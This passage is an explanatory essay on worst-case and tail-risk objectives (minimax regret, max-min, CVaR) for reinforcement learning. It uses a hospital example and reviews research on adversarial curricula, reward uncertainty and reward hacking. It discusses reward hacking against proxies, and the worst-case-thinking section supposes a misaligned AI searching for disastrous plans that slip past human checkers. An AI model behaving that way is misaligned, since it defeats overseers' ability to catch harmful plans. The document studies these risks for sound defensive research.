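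The theorem doesn't cover cases where helping one group means failing another. Suppose policy F cures every untreatable patient but uses up all the hospital's resources, so everyone else dies. Policies A, B and C now have a regret of 100 on the untreatable, while F's largest regret is 90, on ordinary patients. Minimax regret ignores how many patients there are of each type, so if the hospital must pick one of these policies outright, the rule selects F, which saves 5% of patients and lets the other 95% die.

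The ranking by largest regret also depends on which policies are available. If F raised the untreatable only to 60, the hospital wouldn't choose it, but including it would give A and B the same largest regret, 60, and erase B's advantage over A. This can't happen with CVaR, which scores each policy on its own.

### Building mazes that can be solved

Dennis and colleagues turned minimax regret into a training method called PAIRED. An adversary designs the tasks, which in their main experiments are grid mazes, by placing the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks. The agent has to find the goal while seeing only a small area around itself.

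They also trained a plain max-min adversary, which learned to build mazes with an unreachable goal. Every policy fails in such a maze, so the agent learned nothing from it.

PAIRED adds a second agent, the antagonist, which is on the adversary's side. The agent being trained is the protagonist. Each round runs as follows:

1. The adversary builds a maze.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each try it several times.
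3. The method estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the adversary and the antagonist to increase this difference, and the protagonist to reduce it.

In an unsolvable maze, both agents score 0 and the adversary earns nothing. The adversary does best with mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Faster solutions score higher, so the easiest of these mazes brings the largest reward. As the protagonist learns to solve the easier mazes, the adversary has to find harder ones.

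If training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist together respond as well as possible, the protagonist's policy minimises the largest regret, but training isn't guaranteed to reach one. In practice, PAIRED produced longer solvable mazes as training went on, and its agents solved more complex mazes than agents trained on random or max-min mazes. A further test used mazes that a person had designed, with ten attempts for each of five training runs.

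| Test maze | Trained on random mazes | Trained with max-min adversary | Trained with PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Maze | 0% | 0% | 18% |

PAIRED was clearly better, although its agents still failed in most attempts. On easier test mazes the methods were closer.

A test on the simulated hopper shows how a max-min adversary can destroy a policy that was learning. The adversary twisted the robot's joints, and over 300 rounds the researchers raised the adversary's strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own. At full strength, the max-min adversary could make hopping impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary had the same strength but kept the task solvable, and the robot trained against it also coped better with changes in mass and friction. Pinto and colleagues had to limit the adversary's force by hand to keep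 it from making the task impossible.

Hopeless tasks can still slow PAIRED down if they are too common at the start. In another version, the adversary chose the contents of the grid one square at a time. The longest paths that agents solved averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the main version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that this adversary, when untrained, builds mostly impossible mazes. Neither agent can then learn, and a regret of zero gives the adversary no signal about what to change. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) later brought PAIRED level with the leading methods that store and replay useful mazes, partly by rewarding the adversary and agents for more varied behaviour.

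### When the largest regret cannot be reduced

Some regret can be unavoidable under minimax regret. Suppose the hospital also treats the two indistinguishable diseases described earlier, where the drug that cures one kills patients with the other. Choosing a drug by coin toss has a value of 50 out of a possible 100 on each disease, so its regret is 50 on both. No policy has lower regret on both.

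If policies A and B both include the coin toss, each has a largest regret of 50. Their regrets of 40 on frail patients and 15 on ordinary ones no longer matter, so the policies tie.

This also stops learning, a problem that *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* calls regret stagnation. Its main example is a T-shaped maze with a goal at one end of the crossbar. The agent can't see which end, and gets a reward of 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. Guessing gives an average reward of 0, so its regret is 1. The reward in other mazes is at most 0.9, so the regret there can't exceed 0.9 even if the agent never finds the goal. An adversary that maximises regret will keep showing the agent T-mazes, although the agent has nothing left to learn from them, and almost never show it the ordinary mazes it could learn to solve.

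The proposed remedy deals with tasks in stages:

1. Train the policy to minimise its largest regret over all tasks.
2. Fix its behaviour in every situation that can arise on the tasks the adversary used.
3. Minimise the largest regret on the remaining tasks, changing the policy only in other situations.
4. Repeat until the adversaries have used every task.

The largest regret overall can't rise, because the policy keeps its behaviour on the tasks that determine it. At each stage, the largest regret on the remaining tasks either falls or stays the same. In the hospital, the coin toss would stay fixed and the second stage would select B over A. This requires the policy to distinguish frail and ordinary patients from those with the two diseases. If everyone had the same symptoms, the coin toss would apply to everyone.

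ReMiDi, a practical version of the remedy, runs a few stages of fixed length and keeps a separate collection of tasks for each. Experiments compared it with a standard regret-based method that keeps one collection, and gave both methods exact regrets. One test was a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. Sometimes the agent can see which lever is correct. When it can't, all rewards are ten times as large. A random guess then has a regret of about 19.7, while pulling a wrong lever in the visible case has a regret of 2. Minimax regret therefore gives the agent no reason to learn to pull the lever it has been shown. The standard method failed to learn this, whereas ReMiDi learned it perfectly. Both methods guessed equally well when the answer was hidden.

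They also trained simulated robots on a mix of walking tasks and tasks where the robot had to guess a hidden action and received a large reward or penalty. The table shows the average returns on ordinary walking after this training.

| Robot | Standard regret method | Max-min | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

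These differences are large, but the researchers designed the tasks to cause stagnation. They note that stagnation hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because existing methods estimate regret poorly and so don't always settle on the tasks with the highest regret. ReMiDi also needs to know which observations can arise on which tasks. This is easy to work out for a small maze but hard for a hospital.

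### Estimating the best achievable value

Calculating regret requires knowing the best return any policy could achieve on each task. In the hospital example, the table of values gives this return. For a complex task, the best policy is usually unknown, so *TRACED* (2025) and other recent work rely on substitutes. One substitute uses the highest return the agent has obtained on the task. Another uses the average amount by which results exceed the agent's predictions.

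The first substitute can make a hard task look hopeless. If an agent has never scored above 0 on a task, its best past return and its current return are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0. Similarly, a hospital that had tried only policies A and C would put the best value for frail patients at 20. Policy A would appear to have no regret, and the hospital would have no reason to look for B. Using regret thus avoids Lanier and colleagues' feasibility threshold, but still requires a similar judgement about what is possible.

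In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how much these estimates matter for agents that learn the wrong goal because it nearly always coincides with the right one in training. In one environment, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. A mouse that always goes to the corner misses the cheese in the rare mazes where it is elsewhere. If one maze in 1,000 is like this and each reward is at most 1, the mistake lowers the average return by at most 0.001, so training on the mean may never correct it. The regret in those mazes can be close to 1, so an adversary that maximises regret will concentrate on them.

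Training on random mazes led to the wrong goal in two of three environments unless about 10% of the training mazes distinguished it from the intended goal. With exact regrets and an adversary that could also edit mazes, training worked well in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing mazes tested, down to one in 100,000. With estimated regrets, training with the same adversary did worse than training on random mazes in the most complex environment, where the mouse had to collect keys and open chests. The mouse rarely obtained a high return by chance in the distinguishing mazes, so the regret estimates were too low.

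The same study tested how max-min handles unsolvable tasks. For most training mixes, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the mazes the adversaries collected, compared with 7% to 18% of randomly generated mazes. The resulting agents did badly even in mazes they could have solved. In a similar environment, the regret-based methods quickly discarded mazes with unreachable cheese.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) notes that an equilibrium policy solves every solvable task if the regrets are exact and the rewards meet certain conditions. Regret is difficult to calculate even when the designer has a list of candidate models. Rigter withdrew an earlier claim that his method for that case was exact under certain assumptions, and now offers it only as an approximation.

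Some recent methods avoid estimating the best value. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) trains on tasks that the agent solves some of the time. This excludes impossible tasks and tasks the agent has mastered, but also solvable tasks it hasn't yet solved. The method selects training tasks but doesn't by itself rank finished policies.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) returns to the idea of removing hopeless tasks, but lets the agent discover which ones they are. The goal is to find the largest set of conditions in which staying safe is possible, and a policy that stays safe in all of them. In the paper's example, a car must avoid the vehicle ahead in any weather. A max-min adversary would choose a snowstorm and a speed at which no driver could stop, and the car would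 learn nothing about ordinary roads.

Feasibility-Guided Exploration uses the fact that, in a deterministic environment, one safe run proves that a condition is feasible, while a crash may only mean that the policy is still poor. The method keeps a list of conditions in which some policy has stayed safe and trains a classifier to estimate which others are feasible. It divides training between conditions it hasn't solved yet and solved ones where the current policy has got worse. On difficult starting conditions for simulated robots, its policies stayed safe in over 50% more cases than those of the best earlier method.

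The proof of feasibility works only when outcomes don't depend on chance. In a hospital they partly do, so one survivor shows only that survival is possible. If a single recovery were enough to count a patient type as treatable, policy D's one success in 100 would put the untreatable patients back on the list.

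## Whether the task probabilities can be trusted

CVaR weights each task by its probability, while max-min needs only a list of tasks. The choice between them therefore depends partly on how wrong the designer's probabilities could be.

### What CVaR guarantees under wrong probabilities

As the dual form showed, CVaR guarantees a minimum average as long as no task is more than 1/α times as likely as the designer believes. Let p_i be the probability that the designer gives task i, q_i its true probability, and v_i the policy's value on it. If q_i ≤ L·p_i for every task, then

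true mean = Σ q_i v_i ≥ CVaR(α) whenever α ≤ 1/L.

The designer needs an upper limit on the error but doesn't need to know which tasks it affects.

Suppose the hospital believes that 5% of its patients are untreatable, 1% frail and 94% ordinary, while the true shares are still 5%, 15% and 80%. Frail patients are 15 times as common as the hospital believes, so α must be at most 1/15, or about 0.067. It must also exceed the untreatable share of 0.05, or every policy scores 0. At α = 1/15, the tail contains the untreatable, the frail and a few ordinary patients. The CVaR of policy B is

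(0.05 × 0 + 0.01 × 60 + 0.00667 × 75) / 0.0667 = 16.5.

Policy B has the best guarantee, 16.5, compared with 12 for A and 1.75 for C. But this is far below B's true mean of 69, because the guarantee has to hold for a mix in which 75% of patients are untreatable. If the hospital were sure of the untreatable share and knew only that the frail share was at most 15%, the worst mix would be the true one. B's guarantee would then be 69 and A's 75, so the hospital would choose A instead.

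Wrong probabilities can also change which policy CVaR selects. At α = 0.20, B scores 45 and A 15 with the true shares, but the hospital's mistaken shares give A 64 and B 55.5, so the hospital chooses A. The mistaken shares also shrink the range of tail levels at which B has the highest CVaR from 0.05–0.60 to about 0.05–0.087, so the hospital would have to choose α much more carefully. A is guaranteed to average at least 64 only if no type of patient is more than five times as common as the hospital believes. In a town where 40% of patients are frail and 55% ordinary, for example, A would average only 57.5.

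Hopeless tasks limit how much error the guarantee can cover. Since α must exceed the unavoidable share p₀, L must be below 1/p₀. If 5% of patients are untreatable, the guarantee covers only errors of less than a factor of 20. Guaranteeing the true tail average is harder than guaranteeing the true mean, because the limits 1/α and L multiply. The true CVaR at level α is at least the CVaR that the designer calculates at level α/L. For α = 0.20 and L = 15, the designer would have to use a level of 0.013, which is below the 5% share of untreatable patients, so every policy would score 0.

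Max-min does better here if the hospital trusts its records on the share of untreatable patients. If that share is 5%, policy B averages at least 0.95 × 60 = 57 however the other patients split between frail and ordinary, while policy A guarantees only 19.

### A list of tasks is also a judgement

Someone still has to choose which types of patient go on the max-min list. B scores at least 60 for frail and ordinary patients, but only 4 for the one patient in 10,000 with the metabolic disorder. Hospital staff who don't know about the disorder will leave it off the list or, equivalently, give it a probability of zero under CVaR, so neither objective will protect these patients.

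Once doctors suspect that the disorder exists, they must decide whether to include it in the max-min objective, and including it switches the choice from B to C. CVaR requires an estimate of how common the disorder is, but a rough estimate is enough. If the true figure were one in 1,000, ten times the estimate, B's CVaR at α = 0.20 would fall by about a third of a point. An error of that size matters much more for a common task, as the example of the frail patients shows.

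Statistical methods for building uncertainty sets still require judgement. Someone has to decide, for example, that it is enough for a set to contain the true environment in 95% of samples and miss it in the other 5%.

### When nobody is sure of the reward

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, the most important uncertainty is often about the reward function. An agent may know exactly how its environment works and still be wrong about what its designers want. Both objectives can handle this uncertainty if we treat each possible reward function as a task and measure a policy's value on that task by its expected return under that reward function.

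The hospital has the same problem when it sets a return for death. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% probability that the right figure is 0, an 8% probability that it is −500 and a 2% probability that it is −2,000. For policies A, B and D, the means over all patients under each figure are the ones calculated earlier.

| Return for death | Probability | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 75 | 69 | 1.95 |
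| −500 | 8% | −10 | 14 | −22.8 |
| −2,000 | 2% | −265 | −151 | −97 |
| Mean | | 61.4 | 60.2 | −2.0 |
| CVaR at α = 0.20 | | 7 | 25 | −17.8 |
| Minimum | | −265 | −151 | −97 |

The mean selects A and CVaR selects B. Max-min selects D because of a reward function that the hospital considers 98% likely to be wrong.

Reward functions, unlike patient types, also raise a problem of scale. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best under it, but can change which policy max-min selects. If the hospital divided every return under the −2,000 function by 20, the three policies would score −13.25, −7.55 and −4.85 under it. D's minimum would then be −22.8, from the −500 function, and max-min would select B. CVaR also depends on scale, so a designer has to put the reward functions on a common scale before using either objective.

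Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, apply CVaR to reward functions that an agent infers from watching someone perform a task. A few demonstrations usually fit many reward functions. Bayesian inference gives each one a probability, based on a prior belief and on how well it explains the demonstrator's actions, and the result is called the posterior. Their method, BROIL, maximises

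λ · (mean over reward functions) + (1 − λ) · CVaR(α),

where λ runs from 0 (only the tail counts) to 1 (only the mean counts). Because the environment's transition probabilities are known, this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. A grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop, not counting the time to work out the posterior.

One test used only a prior over reward functions, without demonstrations. A factory has machines that age through four states, and in each state it can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low average cost, but the small chance of a very high cost grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from this prior and set α to 0.01. At λ = 1, the policy never replaced parts. At λ = 0, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third states and always did in the fourth. Intermediate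 values of λ greatly improved the tail with only a small loss of expected return.

In the other test, an agent had to cross a grid of white and red cells to reach an exit. It saw one demonstration, which stayed on white cells and didn't cover the top right of the grid. The demonstration suggested that red was worse than white but not by how much. With 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and α = 0.05, BROIL did better than LPAL, a max-min method, on both expected return and CVaR. LPAL optimises for the worst reward function even if the demonstration contradicts it. Its policy avoided red but was often slow to reach the exit, because it moved very randomly in trying to match the demonstrator's mix of cells. The comparison is somewhat unfair to max-min because LPAL needs an accurate estimate of that mix, which normally takes many demonstrations.

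The same posterior could also lead to opposite kinds of caution. When BROIL scored policies by their return and used λ = 0, the agent took a short cut through a red cell, because white cells might be penalised almost as heavily and a short path limits the total penalty. When it scored policies by their return relative to the demonstrator's, the agent avoided red cells altogether. Even if the probabilities can be trusted, what a cautious agent should do therefore also depends on what the designer counts as a loss.

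### Learning when to be cautious

BROIL needs a posterior, which is hard to calculate for complex tasks. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) approximates one with an ensemble of neural networks that learn the reward function from the same data but start from different random weights. Their predictions tend to be similar on familiar inputs and different on unfamiliar ones. The policy then trains on the k networks, out of N chosen at random, that give it the lowest expected reward, which approximates CVaR at α = k/N.

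In their simplest task, the agent saw a handwritten digit and chose among eleven actions. Naming the correct digit earned 1 and naming a wrong one earned 0. The eleventh action, which amounts to asking for help, always earned 0.25, but nobody told the agent that it was special. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent saw pictures of clothes and letters and got no further feedback. With k = 1 and N = 20, it asked for help on 89% of the clothes and 68% of the letters. These rates were 46 and 69 times those of a baseline that maximised the predicted reward. The letters on which it didn't ask for help, such as "o" and "s", looked like digits. On familiar digits, it asked for help less than 2% of the time.

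Those rates come from optimising the policy separately for each picture. When one policy had to do well on average over all the new pictures, the agent asked for help on only 29% of the clothes and at most 6% of the letters. A network that predicts low rewards for one picture may predict high rewards for another, so averaging over pictures hides much of the disagreement between networks. The agent's caution therefore depended on how the problem was divided into tasks, even with the same ensemble and k/N.

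The method also worked where no single action was always safe. In a driving game, obstacles appeared only beside the road during training but could also appear on it during testing. Agents that maximised the average predicted reward drove at nearly full speed, because nothing in their training had shown that obstacles on the road were bad. More cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. The tail average emphasised the networks in the ensemble that had generalised from collisions beside the road.

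When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained the ensemble on 1% of the digits, lowering k/N no longer made the agent more cautious. It didn't ask for help more often, because the networks had learned too little to predict that asking brought a small but reliable reward. With 10% of the digits, the effect returned and was even stronger than with all of them.

### Every reward that correlates with the proxy

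Max-min does not need a posterior if the designer can describe the set of plausible rewards another way. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) define such a set for agents trained on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Reward hacking occurs when an agent raises the proxy in ways that lower the true reward. They assume that the designer has a reference policy with acceptable behaviour, and that the proxy and the true reward have correlation r on the states and actions this policy visits. Their uncertainty set contains every reward function that has that correlation with the proxy and the same mean and spread under the reference policy.

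The worst case has an exact formula. Scale the rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Let P be the new policy's average proxy reward, and let χ² measure how far its visits to states and actions differ from those of the reference policy. The worst-case return is then

r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²).

Every reward function in the set is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a part uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary controls only that part, and uses it to penalise whatever the new policy does more often than the reference policy, apart from what the change in the proxy already explains. The formula is positive when P is positive and χ² is below P²/(1 − r²). For a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation, the limit on χ² is 1.19 at r = 0.4 and 5.26 at r = 0.9, so a better proxy allows the agent to depart further from the reference policy.

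If the true reward is in the set, the formula multiplied by the true reward's standard deviation is a lower bound on the improvement over the reference policy. This holds only if the new policy avoids every state and action that the reference policy never visits, because the correlation doesn't restrict rewards there and the adversary can make them arbitrarily low.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO, which maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The table shows average true returns, which neither method could use in training.

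| Environment | r in training | Reference policy | ORPO | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic response | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Watering tomatoes | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

Max-min beat the reference policy in all five environments, while ORPO did worse than the reference policy in the pandemic environment. ORPO had a higher return than max-min in three of the five, but its setting was tuned with the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have.

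In the first four environments, the max-min policies had worst-case returns of about −268, −63, −1.7 and −1.4, counting only states and actions that the reference policy visited. The reference policy scores 0 on this measure because its P and χ² are both 0. The actual returns improved, but training did not find a policy with as good a guarantee as the one it started with. ORPO's worst cases were usually much lower, but on the tomato task a version of ORPO with a better estimate of the visit frequencies scored −1.1.

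The method also requires someone to supply a different number, r, in place of task probabilities. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case return, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. A poor choice greatly reduced the max-min policy's true return on the tomato task, which was 8.24 at r = 0.4 but 0.13 at r = 0.1 and 0.37 at r = 0.9, both far below the reference policy's return. Liu and colleagues suggest that a designer who can find out the true reward for a sample of states and actions should estimate r from that sample and use the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval.

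Using a smaller set of possible rewards, each a weighted sum of known features such as infections and the severity of restrictions, raised the true return in the pandemic environment from −11.0 to −9.9. But the policy lost much of its worst-case advantage when the true reward included a feature the designer had left out.

### Controlling the tail as data arrive

A system that receives feedback while in use can correct itself instead of relying on probabilities from before deployment. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, control CVaR in this way even if an adversary chooses the data. They count losses instead of returns. The system has one adjustable setting, such as how toxic a chatbot's answer may be before a filter blocks it. Each round runs as follows:

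1. Apply the current setting and observe the loss R.
2. Compute a score, c + max(R − c, 0)/α, where c is the current guess at the threshold where the tail begins.
3. Make the setting stricter if the score is above the target, and looser if it is below.
4. Update c using all the losses so far.

The score comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula, rewritten for losses. It turns CVaR into an average over rounds, which a simple correction after each round can control. After T rounds, the CVaR of the losses that occurred is at most the target plus C/√T, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the data. The proof requires bounded losses but makes no assumption about where they come from.

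One experiment used the filter to choose among answers from a small language model and made those answers more toxic over time, with sudden jumps in one version. A second toxicity classifier stood in for human judgement. With a target of 0.1 and α = 0.15, the realised CVaR settled near the target whether or not the data shifted. A fixed filter, calibrated on the first 1,000 samples, blocked far more than necessary. The method also kept the tail losses of a portfolio of US shares and government bonds close to a target of 0.01 between 1991 and 2025, with modest rises during crises.

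The proved guarantee is much weaker than these results. With losses between 0 and 1 and α = 0.15, the constants in the proof allow the CVaR to exceed the target by more than 0.15 after 10,000 rounds, which is more than the toxicity target. The guarantee also applies to the sequence of rounds as a whole, so it doesn't rule out a disaster early on.

The method does not work when some failures are unavoidable, because its proof assumes that the strictest setting always brings the lowest possible loss. A chatbot meets this assumption if its strictest setting withholds every answer, since an answer that nobody sees does no harm. The hospital has no such setting, because refusing treatment saves nobody. If the hospital counts losses as 100 minus the return, the untreatable patients alone contribute 0.05 × 100 / 0.20 = 25 to its CVaR at α = 0.20, so no adjustment can meet a target below 25.

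### Arguments for worst-case thinking in alignment

Many alignment researchers deliberately assume the worst. The Alignment Forum essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes six reasons for doing so and argues that people often confuse them.

Of the reasons to distrust the task probabilities, the one that comes closest to justifying max-min is that something may be optimising against the designer. Suppose ten clever people check the plans of an AI system with bad aims. Even if only a tiny fraction of possible plans would be disastrous and get past the checkers, the system will look for those plans. An opponent can make a one-in-a-million task certain, which multiplies its probability by a million. L in the CVaR guarantee is then a million, and α would have to be at most one in a million, where CVaR is almost the same as max-min.

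Sometimes most of the available options are bad, but nothing is searching for the bad ones. Training might produce a misaligned system simply because most of the policies it could find are misaligned. In the essay's example, if half of them were aligned, the chance of a good outcome would be 50%, whereas an opponent would pick from the bad half every time. Probabilities are meaningful in this situation, which is a reason to estimate them carefully rather than ignore them.

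Cryptographers design codes for the worst case, as if an eavesdropper read every message, because a code that works then will also work in easier conditions. Alignment researchers similarly look for training methods that don't rely on tools for understanding a model's internals, even if they expect to have such tools.

The other three reasons concern how researchers should plan their work. Effort makes the most difference in scenarios where success and failure are about equally likely. These scenarios are worse than expected for someone who thinks disaster is less likely than not, but better than expected for a pessimist. A project may also face a hundred possible failures, such as a terrorist joining the team that labels the training data. Each is unlikely, but together they can justify attention to each one. Finally, people tend to be too optimistic about their plans. These arguments depend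 on at least rough probabilities, so they don't support an objective that ignores probabilities.

In the comments, one critic objected that worst-case assumptions usually make machine learning problems impossible. The objection rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, that no learning algorithm beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. A researcher can assume the worst about one aspect of the environment, but has to choose it from many candidates, which is again the problem of choosing the uncertainty set. Another commenter replied that good predictions may be impossible in the worst case, but low regret is still a sensible goal, which is the argument for minimax regret.

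Others disagreed about whether a max-min solution is useful even when someone can find it. One argued that it will usually be unacceptably bad. Another replied that any solution acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, because a minimum is never above the mean. Both can be right, depending on how high the minimum is. A hospital that can guarantee every patient a value of 60 need not worry about its patient shares. But when the best achievable minimum is 1, as under policy D, maximising it guarantees almost nothing, and the hospital needs its estimates of the patient shares to find a better policy.

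## How hard each objective is to solve exactly

So far the hospital has compared a handful of ready-made policies. A planner usually has to find the best of all possible policies, and their number grows very fast with the number of states. With 20 states and three drugs, there are about 3.5 billion ways to assign one drug to each state, not counting policies that randomise or use the patient's history.

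If the environment is known and the objective is the mean, dynamic programming avoids this search by working backwards. A state's value is the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state, under the action that makes this sum largest. This works because the best treatment from tomorrow onwards depends only on tomorrow's state, not on how the patient got there. Worst-case and tail objectives can break this property, and are much harder to optimise when they do.

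### Planning backwards against an adversary

A robust Markov decision process allows the same backward planning if its uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice in one state doesn't limit its choice in any other. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, give the basic step. Let v be the current estimate of the state values, 𝒫(s) the transition probabilities the adversary may choose in state s, and d(a) the probability with which the policy takes action a there. The new estimate is

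v_new(s) = max over d of [ min over p in 𝒫(s) of Σ_a d(a) · ( r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | a) v(s′) ) ],

where the last sum runs over the next states s′. Repeating this step in every state leads to the one set of values that it leaves unchanged. Those are the best worst-case values, and the maximising d in each state gives a policy that achieves them without any memory.

When choices in different states are linked, backward planning gives the wrong answer. Suppose a treatment has two stages, and surviving both is worth 100. Some patients have a 90% chance of surviving the first stage and a 50% chance of surviving the second, and for the others these chances are reversed. Either way, 45% survive both stages, so the worst-case value is 45. Backward planning assumes a 50% chance in each stage, which gives 25, although no patient faces those odds in both.

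To get 45, the planner must track which type of patient it assumed. With general uncertainty sets, the choices in all states may be linked, and Lobo and colleagues cite a 2004 proof by Bagnell that the problem is then NP-hard. No known method therefore solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

A list of tasks is a linked set because, for example, a patient who is frail in one state is frail in all of them. The designer can replace the list with a larger rectangular set that contains it. The guarantee still holds, but it may be far too cautious, as when it drops from 45 to 25.

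### One policy for many models

A designer who has probabilities for the possible models can maximise a quantile or the CVaR of the expected return over those models. Chen and Bowling cite a proof by Delage that maximising a quantile is NP-hard when the distribution over rewards or transition probabilities can take any form, even if episodes have only a few steps. Some special cases are easier to solve. For example, if only the rewards are uncertain and they are normally distributed, standard optimisation software can solve the problem efficiently.

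For CVaR, Lobo and colleagues study the same mixture of mean and tail average as BROIL, but with uncertain transition probabilities instead of uncertain rewards. They show that finding the best memoryless policy, one that depends only on the current state, is NP-hard whether or not the policy may randomise. Their proof relies on an earlier result that maximising the plain mean over several models is already NP-hard. The proof therefore rules out an efficient method that works for every tail level, but it doesn't show that any particular level below 1 is hard. The difficulty it identifies comes from using one memoryless policy for several models, not from the tail average.

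Averaging the models into one and solving that is easier, but it can overestimate how well the resulting policy will do. Lobo and colleagues tested this on small random problems with five states, three actions and 100 observations. The policies did worse on average than the plan predicted, because a planner tends to choose actions whose estimated values happen to be too high. The bias disappeared when they computed each policy's return separately in every model and averaged the returns, but optimising that average exactly is NP-hard.

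They also give an exact method for finding the best deterministic memoryless policy, but it works only on small problems. Deterministic policies have some appeal in medicine because, as they note, randomising treatments outside a trial may be unethical.

### The k-of-N game

Chen and Bowling looked for objectives that a planner can optimise efficiently for any distribution over models. They studied percentile measures, which are objectives defined by the weight they give to each percentile of the models, ordered from the policy's worst to its best. The mean weights all percentiles equally, the minimum puts all the weight on the worst model, and a quantile puts it all on one percentile. CVaR spreads its weight evenly over the lowest fraction α.

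The paper defines its family of objectives through a game. N models are drawn at random, an adversary keeps the k on which the policy does worst, and one of those k is picked at random. The agent then acts without knowing which model it faces. With k = N = 1, its expected score is the mean over the models, and with k = 1 and a large N, it is close to the minimum. If k/N stays at α while N grows, the score approaches CVaR at level α. The table shows these scores for policies A and B in the original hospital, with patient types as the models.

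| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 (the mean) | 75 | 69 |
| 1-of-5 | 38.4 | 51.3 |
| 10-of-50 | 22.8 | 46.7 |
| CVaR at α = 0.20 | 15 | 45 |

The agent learns a policy for this game as follows:

1. Draw N models from the distribution.
2. Compute the current policy's expected return in each, and sort the models by it.
3. Pick one of the worst k at random.
4. For every situation the agent could be in, work out how much better or worse each action would have been than the current policy in that model, and add the difference to a running total for that action.
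5. In each situation, choose actions with probabilities proportional to their positive totals.
6. Return to step 1.

The running totals measure a different kind of regret from minimax regret, because they compare actions within one model. After enough rounds, the policy is very likely to be within ε of the best k-of-N score. The time this takes grows polynomially with the number of situations where the agent has to choose, and doesn't depend on the number of possible models.

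This is consistent with the NP-hardness of CVaR over models, because the two results concern different kinds of policy. Lobo and colleagues require the policy to act the same way each time it returns to a state, so its expected return contains products of action probabilities, which can create many local optima. Chen and Bowling's policy may choose separately after every history, so its expected return in each model is a linear function of the probabilities it gives to whole sequences of actions. The CVaR of linear functions is concave, so any local optimum is also a global one. A quantile of the same functions isn't concave, which fits Delage's result that it remains hard to optimise for short episodes.

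Using memory makes the problem larger because the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Chen and Bowling tested the method on a simplified diabetes problem with nine states, three insulin doses and three decisions a day. This problem has 6,813 histories at which the patient must choose a dose. With six decisions there would be about 134 million. If only the rewards are uncertain and the agent doesn't see them while acting, it learns nothing useful from past states. It then needs only the current state and the time, and the running time is polynomial in the length of the episode too.

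On the diabetes problem, each policy was evaluated on more than 10,000 sampled patients. The policy that was optimal for the average patient did poorly, and the 1-of-1 policy, which maximises the average over patients, was better almost everywhere. The 10-of-50 policy did slightly better than the 1-of-5 policy for the worst-off fifth of patients but worse for the others.

Chen and Bowling also prove that, under some technical conditions, a similar method can approximate any percentile measure whose weights never increase from worse to better percentiles. CVaR qualifies, but a quantile does not, because it gives all the weight to one percentile and none to the worse ones. Chen and Bowling conjecture that efficient optimisation requires some form of this condition on the weights.

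### The tail of a whole episode or of each step

The tail can also consist of individual returns in a single known environment. Static CVaR applies the tail average once, to the returns of whole episodes. Iterated CVaR applies the tail average again at every step, as Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, describe:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + CVaR(α) of V(s′) },

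where s′ is the random next state.

Suppose a patient needs two operations, each with an independent 20% chance of a complication. The return is 100, minus 50 for each complication. Both operations have complications for 4% of patients, and exactly one does for 32%. At α = 0.20, static CVaR is (0.04 × 0 + 0.16 × 50) / 0.20 = 40. Iterated CVaR averages over only the worst 20% of outcomes at each operation, all of which are complications, so it equals 0.

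Du and colleagues recommend the iterated version for applications such as clinical treatment and unmanned helicopters, where some states are unacceptable at any time. They consider the static version more suitable for finance, where a bad outcome loses more money but isn't fatal.

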